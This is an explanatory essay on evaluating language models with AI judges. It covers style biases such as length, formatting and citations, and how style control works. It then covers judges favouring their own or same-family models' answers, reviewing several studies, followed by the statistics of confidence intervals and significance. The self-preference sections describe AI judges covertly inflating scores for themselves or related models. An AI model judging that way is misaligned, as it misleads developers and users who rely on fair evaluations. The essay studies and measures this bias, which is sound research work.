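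People respond to style. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) describes a leaderboard on which users of a chat application occasionally choose between two answers mid-conversation. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the alternative won 20% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users also preferred answers with more formatting. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often returned plain text and tended to rank lower. Controlling for Markdown alone moved o3 from ninth place to fifth.

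Users also preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they may associate waiting with careful thought, but adds that unmeasured features could explain the pattern. An AI judge receives both answers complete, so only people could have this preference. Controlling for loading time alone moved the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before answering from second place to seventh. If reasoning both takes time and improves the answer, part of that drop penalizes the model for giving better answers.

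With controls for length, formatting and loading time together, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first. The size of these shifts shows that people, as well as AI judges, favor certain styles. Showing that they favor the same styles would require votes from both on the same answers.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, made this comparison using two datasets of answers to scientific questions. SciArena has 12,249 comparisons judged by 102 researchers, and ResearchQA has 169 usable comparisons judged by people with or working towards doctorates. Four open-weight judges (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 30B and Skywork-Critic 70B) rated the same pairs in both orders. A regression then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning when the other features stayed fixed.

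The table gives the change in percentage points for a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature. Variety of sources is high when an answer spreads its citations over many works instead of citing a few repeatedly. Unique content is the share of an answer's content that the other answer doesn't cover.

| Feature | People, SciArena | Judges, SciArena | People, ResearchQA | Judges, ResearchQA |
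|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of sources | +1.8 | +5.2 to +7.5 | +11.7 | Llama +7.8, Gemma +8.8 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | Llama −2.1, Skywork −12.8 | −6.5 | No clear effect |
| Citations that don't match the reference list | – | – | −10.1 | No clear effect |
| Length | No clear effect | Strongly positive for Gemma and Qwen | +21.4 | +5.9 to +11.2, except Skywork |
| Unique content | +4.2 | Much stronger than for people | No clear effect | Qwen +7.2 |

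The clearest preference that people and AI judges share is for varied sources, though on SciArena the judges' preference is stronger. People also sensibly marked down answers whose citations didn't match the reference list, but the judges showed no clear reaction. A developer who relied on these judges could therefore neglect an error that readers notice.

Length is the hardest effect to correct for with a general rule, because the results differ between datasets. On SciArena, Gemma and Qwen preferred longer answers and people didn't, so this looks like a bias of the judges. On ResearchQA, people preferred longer answers even more strongly than the judges did. But the ResearchQA estimate is weak, because all 169 comparisons are between GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the regression doesn't control for which model wrote which answer. If one model tends to write longer and better answers,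 its quality will appear as an effect of length.

The four judges also differed from one another. Skywork, the only one trained specifically to evaluate answers, showed almost no preference for longer answers, but on SciArena it penalized additional citations far more than people did. Replacing a judge to remove one bias can therefore introduce another.

Changing the judge's instructions may help even less. Hou and colleagues added a sentence meant to reduce length bias, and at least 97% of each judge's decisions stayed the same. Norman and colleagues found almost no length effect, but the two results are consistent only if that finding depends on the judges or prompts they used.

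The regression estimates correlations, so the researchers also edited the reference lists of some ResearchQA answers and left the text alone. Impossible future publication years, wrong past years and scrambled titles each made all four judges less likely to prefer the edited answer, by 6 to 20 percentage points. Swapping the web links between references cost only 2 to 4 points. For every judge, wrong past years cost more than future years, although a paper from the future is obviously an error. The judges evidently look at reference lists, but not necessarily to check whether the sources are real. (They had no access to the cited works, whereas the people did.)

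### What equal style means

Style control removes the tastes a judge shares with people as well as those only the judge has, because the γ's are estimated from the judge's verdicts and reflect both. To predict which answers people will prefer, it would make more sense to remove only the judge's excess. Suppose one standard deviation of length adds 0.40 to the log-odds of winning with the judge and 0.25 with people on the same answers. For a model whose answers are one standard deviation longer than the reference's, full control subtracts 69 Elo points, while removing only the excess subtracts 26. But estimating the excess requires human votes on similar prompts, and the ResearchQA and SciArena results suggest that people's coefficient in one setting may be quite wrong for another. The adjusted score would also still include the effect of any surface features that mislead the voters.

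Another weakness of style control is that it assumes each style feature changes the log-odds of winning by the same amount on every prompt. Suppose headers raise the log-odds by 0.4 on requests for instructions and lower them by 0.4 on requests for personal letters. If the prompts are split evenly between the two, the average coefficient is about 0 and style control removes nothing, although headers influence every verdict. A model that uses headers only for instructions would then win about 60% of the instruction comparisons against an otherwise equal model that never uses headers, and about half of the letter comparisons. This advantage reflects good formatting if readers agree with the judge, but otherwise it is a bias that style control can't detect.

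Hou and colleagues tested one such interaction, between length and variety of sources. It was significant in only one of ten regressions, which is mildly reassuring about those two features. The result does not show whether the effects of formatting vary with the kind of prompt.

Formatting can also be part of what makes an answer good. A table may be the clearest way to compare three insurance policies, and numbered steps make a repair easier to follow. Style control estimates which model would win if both formatted their answers the same way, but users get the formatting along with the content. The uncontrolled score may therefore be more relevant to someone choosing a model for a help desk, provided that customers' preferences match the judge's. For a researcher who wants to know whether a training method improved reasoning, the controlled score is usually more relevant.

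There is a good case for publishing both raw and style-controlled scores. Near the ceiling, the two can differ greatly. In Liu and colleagues' creative-writing results, o3 leads Gemini 2.5 by about 9 Elo points without style control and by about 130 with it. By the regression's estimate, then, Gemini 2.5's near-tie with o3 depends on credit for length and formatting, which a reader could not tell from either score alone.

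When the two scores rank two models in the same order, the four measured features probably don't explain the result, but tone or apparent completeness still might. The choice of judge also matters. In Yorke's experiment, replacing GPT-4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered GPT-4.1 mini's raw score by 4.0 points. With style control and new coefficients for each judge, the difference was 2.0 points. Yorke warns that this doesn't isolate the effect of style, because each fit adjusts for its own judge's reaction to length and formatting. Publishing the γ coefficients with the scores would at least let readers see which preferences the control has removed.

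## Do judges favour their own answers?

In AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo compares every model's answers with its own. If it usually prefers its own, they may be better, but it may also be overrating them, which is called self-preference. A judge can similarly overrate other models in its family, meaning the models that one developer releases under one name, such as Llama or Qwen. It can overrate models trained on its outputs too, which researchers call preference leakage.

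### What a raw gap can't show

Early studies mostly compared a judge's ratings of its own answers with its ratings of other models' answers. In an influential one, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that models better at recognising their own news summaries also preferred them more strongly.

Dubois and colleagues briefly looked at the question in the same year. They had three models judge AlpacaEval answers, always with GPT-4 Turbo's answers as the reference. Each row of the table gives the win rates that one judge produced for four other models.

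| Judge | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4 (June 2023) | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4% | 32.7% | 30.2% | 19.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 28.2% | 20.5% | 16.7% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 45.5% | 34.3% | 28.9% |

Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large both gave themselves win rates below 50% against GPT-4 Turbo, so each ranked it above itself. All three judges put the models in the same order. Mistral Large rated itself 13 to 17 points higher than the other judges did, but it gave every model a higher score than they did, so part of that gap comes from rating GPT-4 Turbo's answers lower rather than rating its own higher.

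Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, write the probability that a judge chooses its own answer as

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(δ + b)),

where δ is the difference in quality between its answer and the rival's, and b is its bias towards itself. A raw rate reveals only the sum of the two. If a judge picks its own answer 70% of the time, δ + b is 0.85. That fits a better model with no bias, an equally good model with a strong bias, and anything in between.

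Separating self-preference from a real difference in quality requires an estimate of quality that doesn't come from the judge being tested. Chen and colleagues had three "gold" judges (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) vote on each pair of answers. The bias score is the win rate a judge gives itself minus the win rate the gold judges give it. On 500 AlpacaEval prompts, Qwen2.5 72B gave itself a win rate of 52.3% against Llama 3.1 70B, Llama gave Qwen 50.0%, and the gold judges gave Qwen 54.5%. By the gold judges' standard, Qwen therefore underrated itself, although comparing its verdicts only with Llama's would suggest slight self-preference.

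The gold judges are also language models, so the researchers checked them against people on 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models. The larger Llama won 66% of the pairs according to the gold judges and 63% according to people. The gold judges and people agreed on only 74 of the pairs, so many of their disagreements cancelled out in the overall win rates.

### Bias or guesswork?

By this measure, small models favour their own answers far more than large ones do. Chen and colleagues had Qwen2.5 models of different sizes judge their own answers against Llama 3.1 70B's. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, gave itself 41.7 points more than the gold judges gave it, while the 14-billion-parameter model gave itself 2.1 points more.

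However, a judge that cannot tell good answers from bad ones would produce the same pattern. Suppose a very weak model deserves to win 5% of its comparisons but, as the judge, picks the winners at random. It would give itself a win rate of 50%, which is 45 points too high, without favouring its own answers.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, test whether judges vote for their own answers out of self-preference or because they are guessing. They use only prompts where the judge's own answer is worse than a reference answer, according to an answer key or outside judges. They record how likely the judge is to vote for its own losing answer. Then they replace that answer with another model's answer that lost to the same reference, and ask the judge again. A judge that guesses will vote for both losing answers about equally often, so only the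 difference between the two rates counts as self-preference.

| Judge | Task | Votes for its own losing answers | Excess over other models' losing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | AlpacaEval | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | AlpacaEval | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B | AlpacaEval | 22.3% | +11.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | AlpacaEval | 43.5% | +22.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Competition mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
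| Llama 3.3 70B | Multiple-choice knowledge | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

The smallest Qwen model voted for losing answers half the time, whether they were its own or another model's, so its apparent self-preference was guesswork. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured by the older method exceeded the control, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. Models differed widely, though, and Gemma 2 9B kept about half of its measured bias.

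The control also reverses the effect of model size. On AlpacaEval, the excess is zero or slightly negative for the three smallest Qwen models and then grows with size. The conflict with Chen and colleagues is mostly about definition, because their score counts a lucky guess in the judge's own favour as self-preference. The excess is also measured only on losing answers. Strong models write few of these, so even a clear bias on them adds little to their overall win rate. If a model loses on 10% of prompts and its excess there is 12 points, its win rate rises by only 1.2 points.

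GPT-4's result comes from a rerun of Panickssery's summary experiment. GPT-4 voted for its own inferior summaries much less often than for other models' inferior summaries, which seriously weakens the best-known early evidence that judges favour their own answers. But the rerun had only 104 such summaries, and GPT-5 decided which ones were inferior.

The control has weaknesses too. Two losing answers may not be equally bad, and a judge may vote for the other model's answer because it is less wrong. Roytburg and colleagues found that judges and their stand-in models had similar overall win rates (a correlation of 0.85), which limits this problem on average. The results also stayed similar when they used only stand-ins that had given the same wrong answer as the judge, so the remaining bias isn't just a judge repeating its own mistake. But if some stand-ins came from the judge's own family,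 the subtraction would also hide part of any preference for related models.

### Judges that rate themselves too low

Self-preference can also be negative. Yang, Hu and colleagues (April 2026) measured it for 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, using only answers of about equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro first scored every model's answers to 100 AlpacaEval prompts on a scale from 0 to 10. Two answers to the same prompt counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other. Each model then judged its own answers against equally good ones in both orders, and a choice counted only if it was the same both times.

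As a baseline, the researchers used equally good pairs of answers from other models and measured how often the judge chose a designated answer in both orders. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat showed the strongest self-preference in the study, choosing its own answer in 74.1% of comparisons, compared with a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, compared with a baseline of 42.2%. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly disfavoured them, and three did neither.

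The baseline corrects for inconsistent verdicts but not for a judge's preferences about style. Since the designated answer can be either one of the pair, the baseline should be about half the judge's consistency rate, whatever style the judge prefers. If a judge prefers long answers but writes short ones, it will mostly choose other models' answers, and its measured self-preference will be negative even though it would treat short answers from any model the same way. This could explain Claude Sonnet 4.5's result, and the opposite could explain LongCat's if it writes in the style it favours as a judge.

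*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style as a factor by having models choose text rather than write it. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each made 30 selections of 20 items from a list of 200 one-sentence story requirements. The same models then rated all 300 selections on a seven-point scale without being told which model had made each one. A simple classifier could still identify the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

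Seven of the ten judges rated their own selections higher than the other models', and Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points. But nearly all the other judges also rated Kimi's selections among the best. The researchers therefore fitted a regression that controlled for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge. With these controls, self-preference was 0.18 points across all ten judges. It was 0.003 points (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.06) without the two judges that gave nearly everything the same one or two scores.

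Leaving out judges after seeing their ratings is a little worrying, but there was also no significant average effect in a version of the regression that kept all ten and let self-preference vary between them. Self-preference varied widely in that version, with a standard deviation of around half a point. So the study is good evidence that judges had no general tendency to favour themselves on this task, but weaker evidence about any particular judge.

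On this reading, the two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The 20 differences that Yang and colleagues list average only about 2 percentage points, because the positive and negative values nearly cancel. The task explains some of the remaining disagreement, since judges can favour their own writing style only when the task involves writing. Self-preference can also change between versions of a model. In Yang and colleagues' test, it was 2 points for DeepSeek-V3-0324 and 23 for the later DeepSeek-V3.2.

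Judges react more uniformly when someone tells them whose answer they are reading. Chae and colleagues labelled selections as "your own selection" or as coming from another language model, sometimes falsely. The "own" label raised the average rating by 0.43 points over the "other" label, and all ten judges gave higher ratings under it. The selection's true source had no significant effect. With research proposals instead of story requirements, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

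Arena-Hard labels the two answers only "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" for the judge, so this bias shouldn't affect its scores unless an answer names the model that wrote it. The bias matters more when a developer asks a model to criticise and improve what it has just written.

### Relatives of the judge

A judge may favour answers from another model in its own family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested this with four families of open-weight models. Judges from all four families compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders, on 194 prompts, making 9,312 judgments. No judge saw its own answers.

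To measure family preference, the researchers kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. They asked, for example, whether Qwen's answers do better with the Qwen judge than with the other three. The more obvious method, which they did not use, is to compare one judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. "Support" here means the average share of a win, with contradictory verdicts counted as ties.

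| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Same answers, different judges | Same judge, different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | +7.6 points | +16.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | +3.4 points | +5.6 points |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | +8.4 points | +5.7 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | +7.6 points | −0.4 points |

With the answers held fixed, all four families show a significant preference for their own answers, averaging 6.7 points. The more obvious measure, in the last column, mainly reflects how good the answers are. It correlates at 0.95 with the families' overall strength, which makes Qwen appear heavily biased and Yi not at all. Qwen's answers were the strongest, and every judge rated them highly. Yi's were the weakest, so its judge could favour them and still rate them no better than the rest.

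This also helps explain why all four families favoured their own answers here, while nearly half of Yang and colleagues' judges rated themselves too low. Yang and colleagues ask whether a judge prefers its own answers to others of equal quality. Awuni and colleagues ask whether it likes those answers more than other judges do. If most judges dislike how a family writes, a judge from that family can rate its own answers too low and still rate them higher than other judges do.

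Controlling for differences in length, style and overall strength barely changed the family preference. Adding verdicts from two human annotators to the regression also made little difference, moving the family effect from 0.370 to 0.382 in log-odds on the comparisons that had them. This makes quality an unlikely explanation, although the annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons.

A more promising explanation is familiarity. The judges could predict text from their own family more easily, giving each token about twice the probability they gave tokens from other families. When the researchers added this difference to the regression, the family effect fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. They warn that this doesn't establish cause, since some other property could make a text both more predictable and better.

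Familiarity would also be a reason to expect preference leakage, because a model trained on a judge's outputs learns to write text that is predictable to the judge, whichever company developed the model. None of the five newer studies tests this directly. The closest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who trained a Llama and a Qwen model on the same set of conversations. The two models then overrated themselves by 2.1 and 1.1 points against each other, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 points for the versions that their developers had trained on different data. Shared training data seems to reduce the differences that self-preference depends on. If so, a judge and the model it rates may be related through their training data even when different companies developed them.

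The four model families in Awuni and colleagues' study are old, and their judges were poor, reversing their verdict in 55.4% of cases when the answers swapped places (78.8% for Gemma). Those reversals count as ties, which pulls the measured preference towards zero. Among consistent verdicts, the family preference was 21.1 points, but these are a selected group, with many more verdicts from Qwen than from Gemma. It is unclear whether current commercial judges have a family preference of similar size.

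### What happens to win rates against a fixed reference?

When the judge is also the reference, self-preference lowers every other model's score. Suppose a judge's bias towards its own answers is 0.5 in log-odds, or 87 Elo points. A rival as good as the reference then scores 38% instead of 50%. A rival that would score 95% with an unbiased judge scores 92%, and one that would score 97% scores 95.1%.

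The ranking doesn't change if the bias is the same against every rival. Near the ceiling the gaps widen slightly, from 2 to about 3 points in this example, because a self-preferring judge has the same effect as a stronger reference. AlpacaEval 2 could therefore rank models well but report misleading percentages. But if the bias comes from familiarity, models that write like the judge would lose less than the others, which would change the ranking.

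In one case close to the ceiling from Chen and colleagues' results, the gold judges gave QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, a 92.4% win rate against Llama 3.1 70B. When Llama was the judge as well as the reference, QwQ's win rate was 87.6%, which is 94 Elo points lower. When QwQ was the judge, its win rate was 93.0%, only 15 Elo points higher than with the gold judges.

Guesswork, rather than self-preference, could again explain Llama's verdicts. Guessing at random on about 11% of the prompts would be enough to lower the score from 92.4% to 87.6%. When one model should win nearly every comparison, nearly every mistake lowers its win rate. A low score from a judge that is also the reference is therefore weak evidence of self-preference, because guessing can have the same effect on the score.

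In the table from Dubois and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo compared four rivals' answers with its own, yet it gave three of the rivals higher scores than Claude 3 Opus did as judge. Two of the three were other OpenAI models, as one would expect if a judge favours models from its own developer, but the third was Mistral Large. Four models are too few to tell whether GPT-4 Turbo was biased.

A judge related to one of the evaluated models raises that model alone, so it can easily change the order. Here are three models with 500 prompts each, first with an unrelated judge and then with one from C's family that turns seven of C's 31 losses into wins:

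| Model | Wins, unrelated judge | Win rate | Wins, judge from C's family | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 475 | 95.0% | 475 | 95.0% |
| B | 472 | 94.4% | 472 | 94.4% |
| C | 469 | 93.8% | 476 | 95.2% |

Those seven verdicts move C from last to first. They amount to 0.27 in log-odds, the same-family effect that Awuni and colleagues found before adding any controls. At win rates around 50%, an effect of this size would flip about 34 verdicts and add nearly 7 points. Near the ceiling it adds only 1.4 points, but the models are so close together that this changes their ranking.

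Arena-Hard v2.0 can have both kinds of distortion because its default judge, GPT-4.1, is an OpenAI model. If GPT-4.1 favours its family, it lowers the scores of every other developer's models on the hard prompts, where the reference is also an OpenAI model. On the creative-writing prompts, where the reference is a Google model, the same preference raises the scores of OpenAI's models. Nobody has measured GPT-4.1's family preference there, but a preference of 0.27 would add 47 Elo points, far more than o3's 9-point lead over Gemini 2.5 in Liu and colleagues' creative-writing results.

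### What helps?

Choosing a judge from a different family than the reference and all the evaluated models removes self-preference and family preference. This is hard on a full leaderboard, because the developers of the best judges also want their models ranked. It is much easier when comparing two models, such as a new version and an old one. Even an unrelated judge may share training data with one of the models, and replacing the judge can introduce other biases. For example, Hou and colleagues found that different judges react differently to citations.

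The usual compromise is to combine verdicts from different models. Li and colleagues did this with GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro on Arena-Hard and compared the resulting ranking of 20 models with Chatbot Arena's. The Spearman correlation was 96.5%, compared with 93.2% for GPT-4 Turbo alone and 95.2% for Gemini alone. The share of model pairs with non-overlapping confidence intervals was 89.5% with both judges and 87.4% with GPT-4 Turbo alone.

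The panel's effect on self-preference is less convincing. GPT-4 Turbo alone placed OpenAI's models an average of 0.6 places higher than people did, and Anthropic's 1.0 places lower. The panel of two judges placed OpenAI's models 0.4 places lower than people did and Anthropic's 0.5 higher. (The paper prints 0.8 and 0.4 for Anthropic, apparently because it divides the total for four models by five.) The panel's averages are closer to zero, but it didn't place individual models more accurately. Its errors over the nine models add up to eight places, compared with seven for GPT-4 Turbo alone. Claude 2.1, for example, went from one place too low to three places too high.

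Awuni and colleagues' results suggest how much a panel can reduce this bias. If a panel has one judge from each of the four families, each model from those families has one related judge out of four, so a preference of 6.7 points shrinks to about 1.7. Most of this advantage cancels out because every family gets a similar one. The remaining bias is the difference between the most and least biased judges, which is at most 5 points, or about 1.3 after averaging. That is still slightly more than the median gap of 1.09 points between neighbours in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2. A model from a fifth family, with no judge on the panel, would get none of the 1.7-point advantage.

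The make-up of a panel therefore affects its verdicts. Panels in which one judge shared a family with one of the two candidates reached a different outcome from the balanced panel in 18.5% of individual comparisons. Removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes. Many of these changes would average out over a benchmark, and some come from the judges' sensitivity to answer order. Awuni and colleagues also cite research showing that judges on a panel tend to make the same mistakes, so adding judges helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent.

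Changing the judge's instructions is cheaper but less reliable. Yang and colleagues had judges pick a winner separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. This reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% in four models with strong self-preference, but the reduction was 69.9% in LongCat and averaged less than 20% in the other three. Asking the judge to reason before giving its verdict did not reliably reduce the bias in their tests or in those of Roytburg and colleagues, where it sometimes increased self-preference in Qwen models.

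Another option is to leave the verdicts alone and correct the scores. Dubois and colleagues suggest that their regression for length could handle other biases if one adds a term for each. This doesn't work for self-preference when there is only one judge. Length varies from prompt to prompt, so the regression can compare a model's longer answers with its shorter ones. But a model is either related to the judge on every prompt or on none, so the regression cannot distinguish favouritism towards a related model from that model giving better answers. With judges from several families, the relationship varies and the regression can estimate the term, as Awuni and colleagues did.

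Subtracting the gold judges' verdicts, as Chen and colleagues do, usefully gives each judge its own correction. But the corrected score is only as good as the gold judges, which also have preferences and belong to model families. If they are good enough to supply the correction, it would usually be simpler to use them as the judges, unless they are too expensive to run on every prompt. The alternative is to correct the judge with human verdicts, which are independent of any model family.

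## When is a gap between two models larger than noise?

When several models are near the ceiling, seven changed verdicts out of 500 can move one of them from last place to first, and chance alone can change that many. If a model has a 95% chance of winning on each of 500 prompts, it will typically win about five more or five fewer than the expected 475.

Chance affects an evaluation in several ways. The developers could have drawn different prompts. The model could have written a different answer to the same prompt, because language models generate text partly at random. The judge could also have returned a different verdict on the same two answers. In addition, the developers chose one judge, one wording of its instructions and one reference, and other choices would have produced other win rates.

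Leaderboards usually calculate an interval from how much the verdicts in a single run vary between prompts. That variation reflects chance in the choice of prompts, the models' answers and the judge's verdicts, so the interval covers all three. It doesn't cover the effect of the judge, its instructions or the reference, because these are the same on every prompt.

| Source of variation | In the usual interval? | What reduces it |
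|---|---|---|
| Which prompts the developers drew | Yes | More prompts |
| Randomness in the models' answers | Yes | More prompts, or several answers to each |
| Randomness in the judge's verdicts | Yes | More prompts, or several verdicts on each |
| Choice of judge and instructions | No | Several judges and wordings |
| Choice of reference | No | Several references |

Changing the judge can move a score by much more than its confidence interval. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) includes Arena-Hard scores from two judges. The open model Yi-34B scored 23.1% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, with an interval of about two points either way, and 46.6% with Claude 3 Opus. The same change of judge raised Claude 3 Sonnet from 46.8% to 63.6%, but lowered a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo only from 78.0% to 76.3%. Claude 3 Opus tended not to call an answer "significantly better",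 which probably explains part of the difference.

Adding prompts doesn't remove the error that comes from the choice of judge and instructions. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found with Chatbot Arena data that 95% intervals that ignore this error contain the right value less often as the data grow. For example, suppose a model's win rate averages 95% over all judges, and the win rate from a single judge typically differs from that average by one percentage point. With 805 prompts, the usual interval based on one judge contains the average about 77% of the time. With 8,050 prompts, the interval is less than a third as wide and contains the average only 36% of the time.

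### Two models on the same prompts

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the prompts of a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger set of possible prompts. The standard error of a win rate is then s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the scores on individual prompts and n is the number of prompts. For plain wins and losses, this is the √(p(1 − p)/n) from earlier. AlpacaEval 2 needs the general formula because its scores are probabilities, which vary less than wins and losses. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the win rate.

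Suppose model A loses 40 of AlpacaEval's 805 comparisons and model B loses 56. Their win rates are 95.0% and 93.0%, with standard errors of 0.77 and 0.90 points. If the two models had faced different prompts, the standard error of the gap would be √(0.77² + 0.90²), or 1.18 points. The gap of 2.0 points would be 1.7 standard errors, slightly too small to be significant at the usual 5% level.

But both models answered the same prompts. If some prompts are hard for both, part of the luck of the draw affects both scores equally and cancels out of the gap. Miller therefore recommends calculating the difference between the two models on each prompt, then the standard error of those differences. For wins and losses, only the prompts with different verdicts matter. If A alone loses on b prompts and B alone on c, then

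standard error of the gap = √(b + c − (c − b)²/n) / n.

The table shows three ways the same 40 and 56 losses could overlap. The last row gives the result of a sign test on the prompts where the two models got different verdicts.

| | Lose together on 3 | Lose together on 24 | Lose together on 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A loses | 37 | 16 | 0 |
| Only B loses | 53 | 32 | 16 |
| Standard error of the gap | 1.18 points | 0.86 points | 0.49 points |
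| 95% interval for the gap | −0.3 to 4.3 | 0.3 to 3.7 | 1.0 to 3.0 |
| Sign test, p-value | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.00003 |

If the two models' losses were unrelated, they would overlap on about three prompts, and a paired test would have no advantage over an unpaired one. With 24 shared losses, the gap is significant. With 40, A never loses where B wins, so the evidence that A is better is very strong. The published win rates are 95.0% and 93.0% in every case, so the verdicts on individual prompts are needed to tell which case applies.

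When those verdicts aren't available, a rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) can help. Wang compared over a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that the paired standard error of a gap is usually about as large as the standard error of one model's score. In the example, that would be 0.8 or 0.9 points, close to the case with 24 shared losses. On the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard v0.1, the rule suggests that a gap between two models at around 96% must exceed about 1.7 points to be larger than noise. The top three scores in the Qwen3 report are within 0.8 points of each other. However, all of Wang's data come from tests with an answer key, and two models may share fewer losses when a judge compares their answers with a reference model's.

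A real gap of two points would be statistically significant only about 64% of the time on an 805-prompt benchmark, given the overlap of 24. Raising that to 80% would take roughly 1,160 prompts, according to Miller's sample-size formula.

All these formulas assume that prompts are independent draws. Arena-Hard v0.1 has two prompts per topic, and a model that does badly on one may well do badly on the other. Miller corrects for this by calculating the standard error from groups of related questions. In reading tests where many questions concern the same passage, this made Anthropic's standard errors up to three times as large. The effect is much smaller with groups of only two. A correlation of 0.2 between scores within a topic raises the standard error by about 10%.

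### Intervals near 100%

The simple normal interval estimates uncertainty from the observed win rate, which makes it unreliable when that rate is near 100%. If a model wins all 805 comparisons, the estimated standard error is zero, as if the true win rate were certainly 100%. If it loses three, the interval extends past 100%.

The Wilson interval avoids this. It contains every possible true win rate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors from the observed one. With an observed win rate p and z = 1.96, its limits are

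(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

| Losses in 805 | Win rate | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 95.03% | 93.53% to 96.53% | 93.30% to 96.33% |
| 8 | 99.01% | 98.32% to 99.69% | 98.05% to 99.50% |
| 3 | 99.63% | 99.21% to 100.05% | 98.91% to 99.87% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% to 100% | 99.53% to 100% |

At a 95% win rate, the two methods barely differ on a benchmark of this size. As the number of losses approaches zero, the normal interval becomes too optimistic, especially at its lower end.

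When a model has no losses, the rule of three gives a quick upper limit on its true loss rate. If that rate is q, the chance of no losses in n comparisons is (1 − q)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once q exceeds about 3/n. With 805 prompts, the true loss rate could plausibly be as high as 0.37%. Wilson's limit is a little higher because it allows 2.5% at each end instead of 5% at one. The approximation is poor for very small samples, but the exact expression still works. If only six comparisons remain after length matching and a model wins them all, its true win rate could be as low as 61%.

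Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* that normal intervals are acceptable for benchmarks with thousands of examples but usually understate uncertainty badly when there are fewer than a few hundred. Near the ceiling, even 805 comparisons can include too few losses for a normal interval to be reliable.

The sign test remains valid when there are few losses, but it has little power to detect a difference. If A has no losses and B has five, the models' results differ on only five prompts, all favouring A. Five coin tosses land the same way 6% of the time, so a perfect score isn't significantly better at the 5% level than a score with five losses, however many prompts are used.

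### The bootstrap and separability

Arena-Hard's developers calculate their intervals with the bootstrap, which imitates collecting new data by resampling the existing data. They draw verdicts at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some appear several times and others not at all. They then fit the Bradley–Terry model to the new set and record every model's score. They repeat this process 100 times, and the middle 95% of a model's scores form its interval.

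Miller considers resampling unnecessary for a simple average, where a formula works just as well. It is more useful for scores from a regression, such as style-controlled scores. At a 100% win rate, it still gives an uncertainty of zero, because resampling 805 wins always produces 805 wins.

The width of an interval also depends on what is resampled. Arena-Hard collects two verdicts on each prompt, and they tend to agree. LMSYS describes resampling the comparisons. If that means single verdicts, the two verdicts on a prompt count as independent evidence and the intervals come out too narrow. The published widths are consistent with this. Claude 3 Sonnet's score of 46.8% had an interval of about two points either way, while 500 independent wins and losses would give more than four, though ties could account for some of the difference. Resampling whole prompts, with every model's verdicts on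 them, would avoid the problem and also give correct intervals for the gaps between models.

The reference model, GPT-4-0314, has a leaderboard score of 50.0% and an interval of zero width because it defines the scale. The other intervals therefore show the uncertainty in each model's strength relative to the reference. Wang points out that one interval per model can't describe every comparison. If two similar models both differ unpredictably from the reference but hardly at all from each other, their separate intervals exaggerate the uncertainty about the gap between them.

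Li and colleagues nevertheless use these intervals to measure how well a benchmark tells models apart. Separability is the share of model pairs whose 95% intervals don't overlap. They calculated it for 20 models, which form 190 pairs:

| Benchmark | Separability | Pairs separated |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 87.4% | 166 |
| Chatbot Arena (human votes) | 85.8% | 163 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 83.2% | 158 |
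| MT-Bench | 22.6% | 43 |

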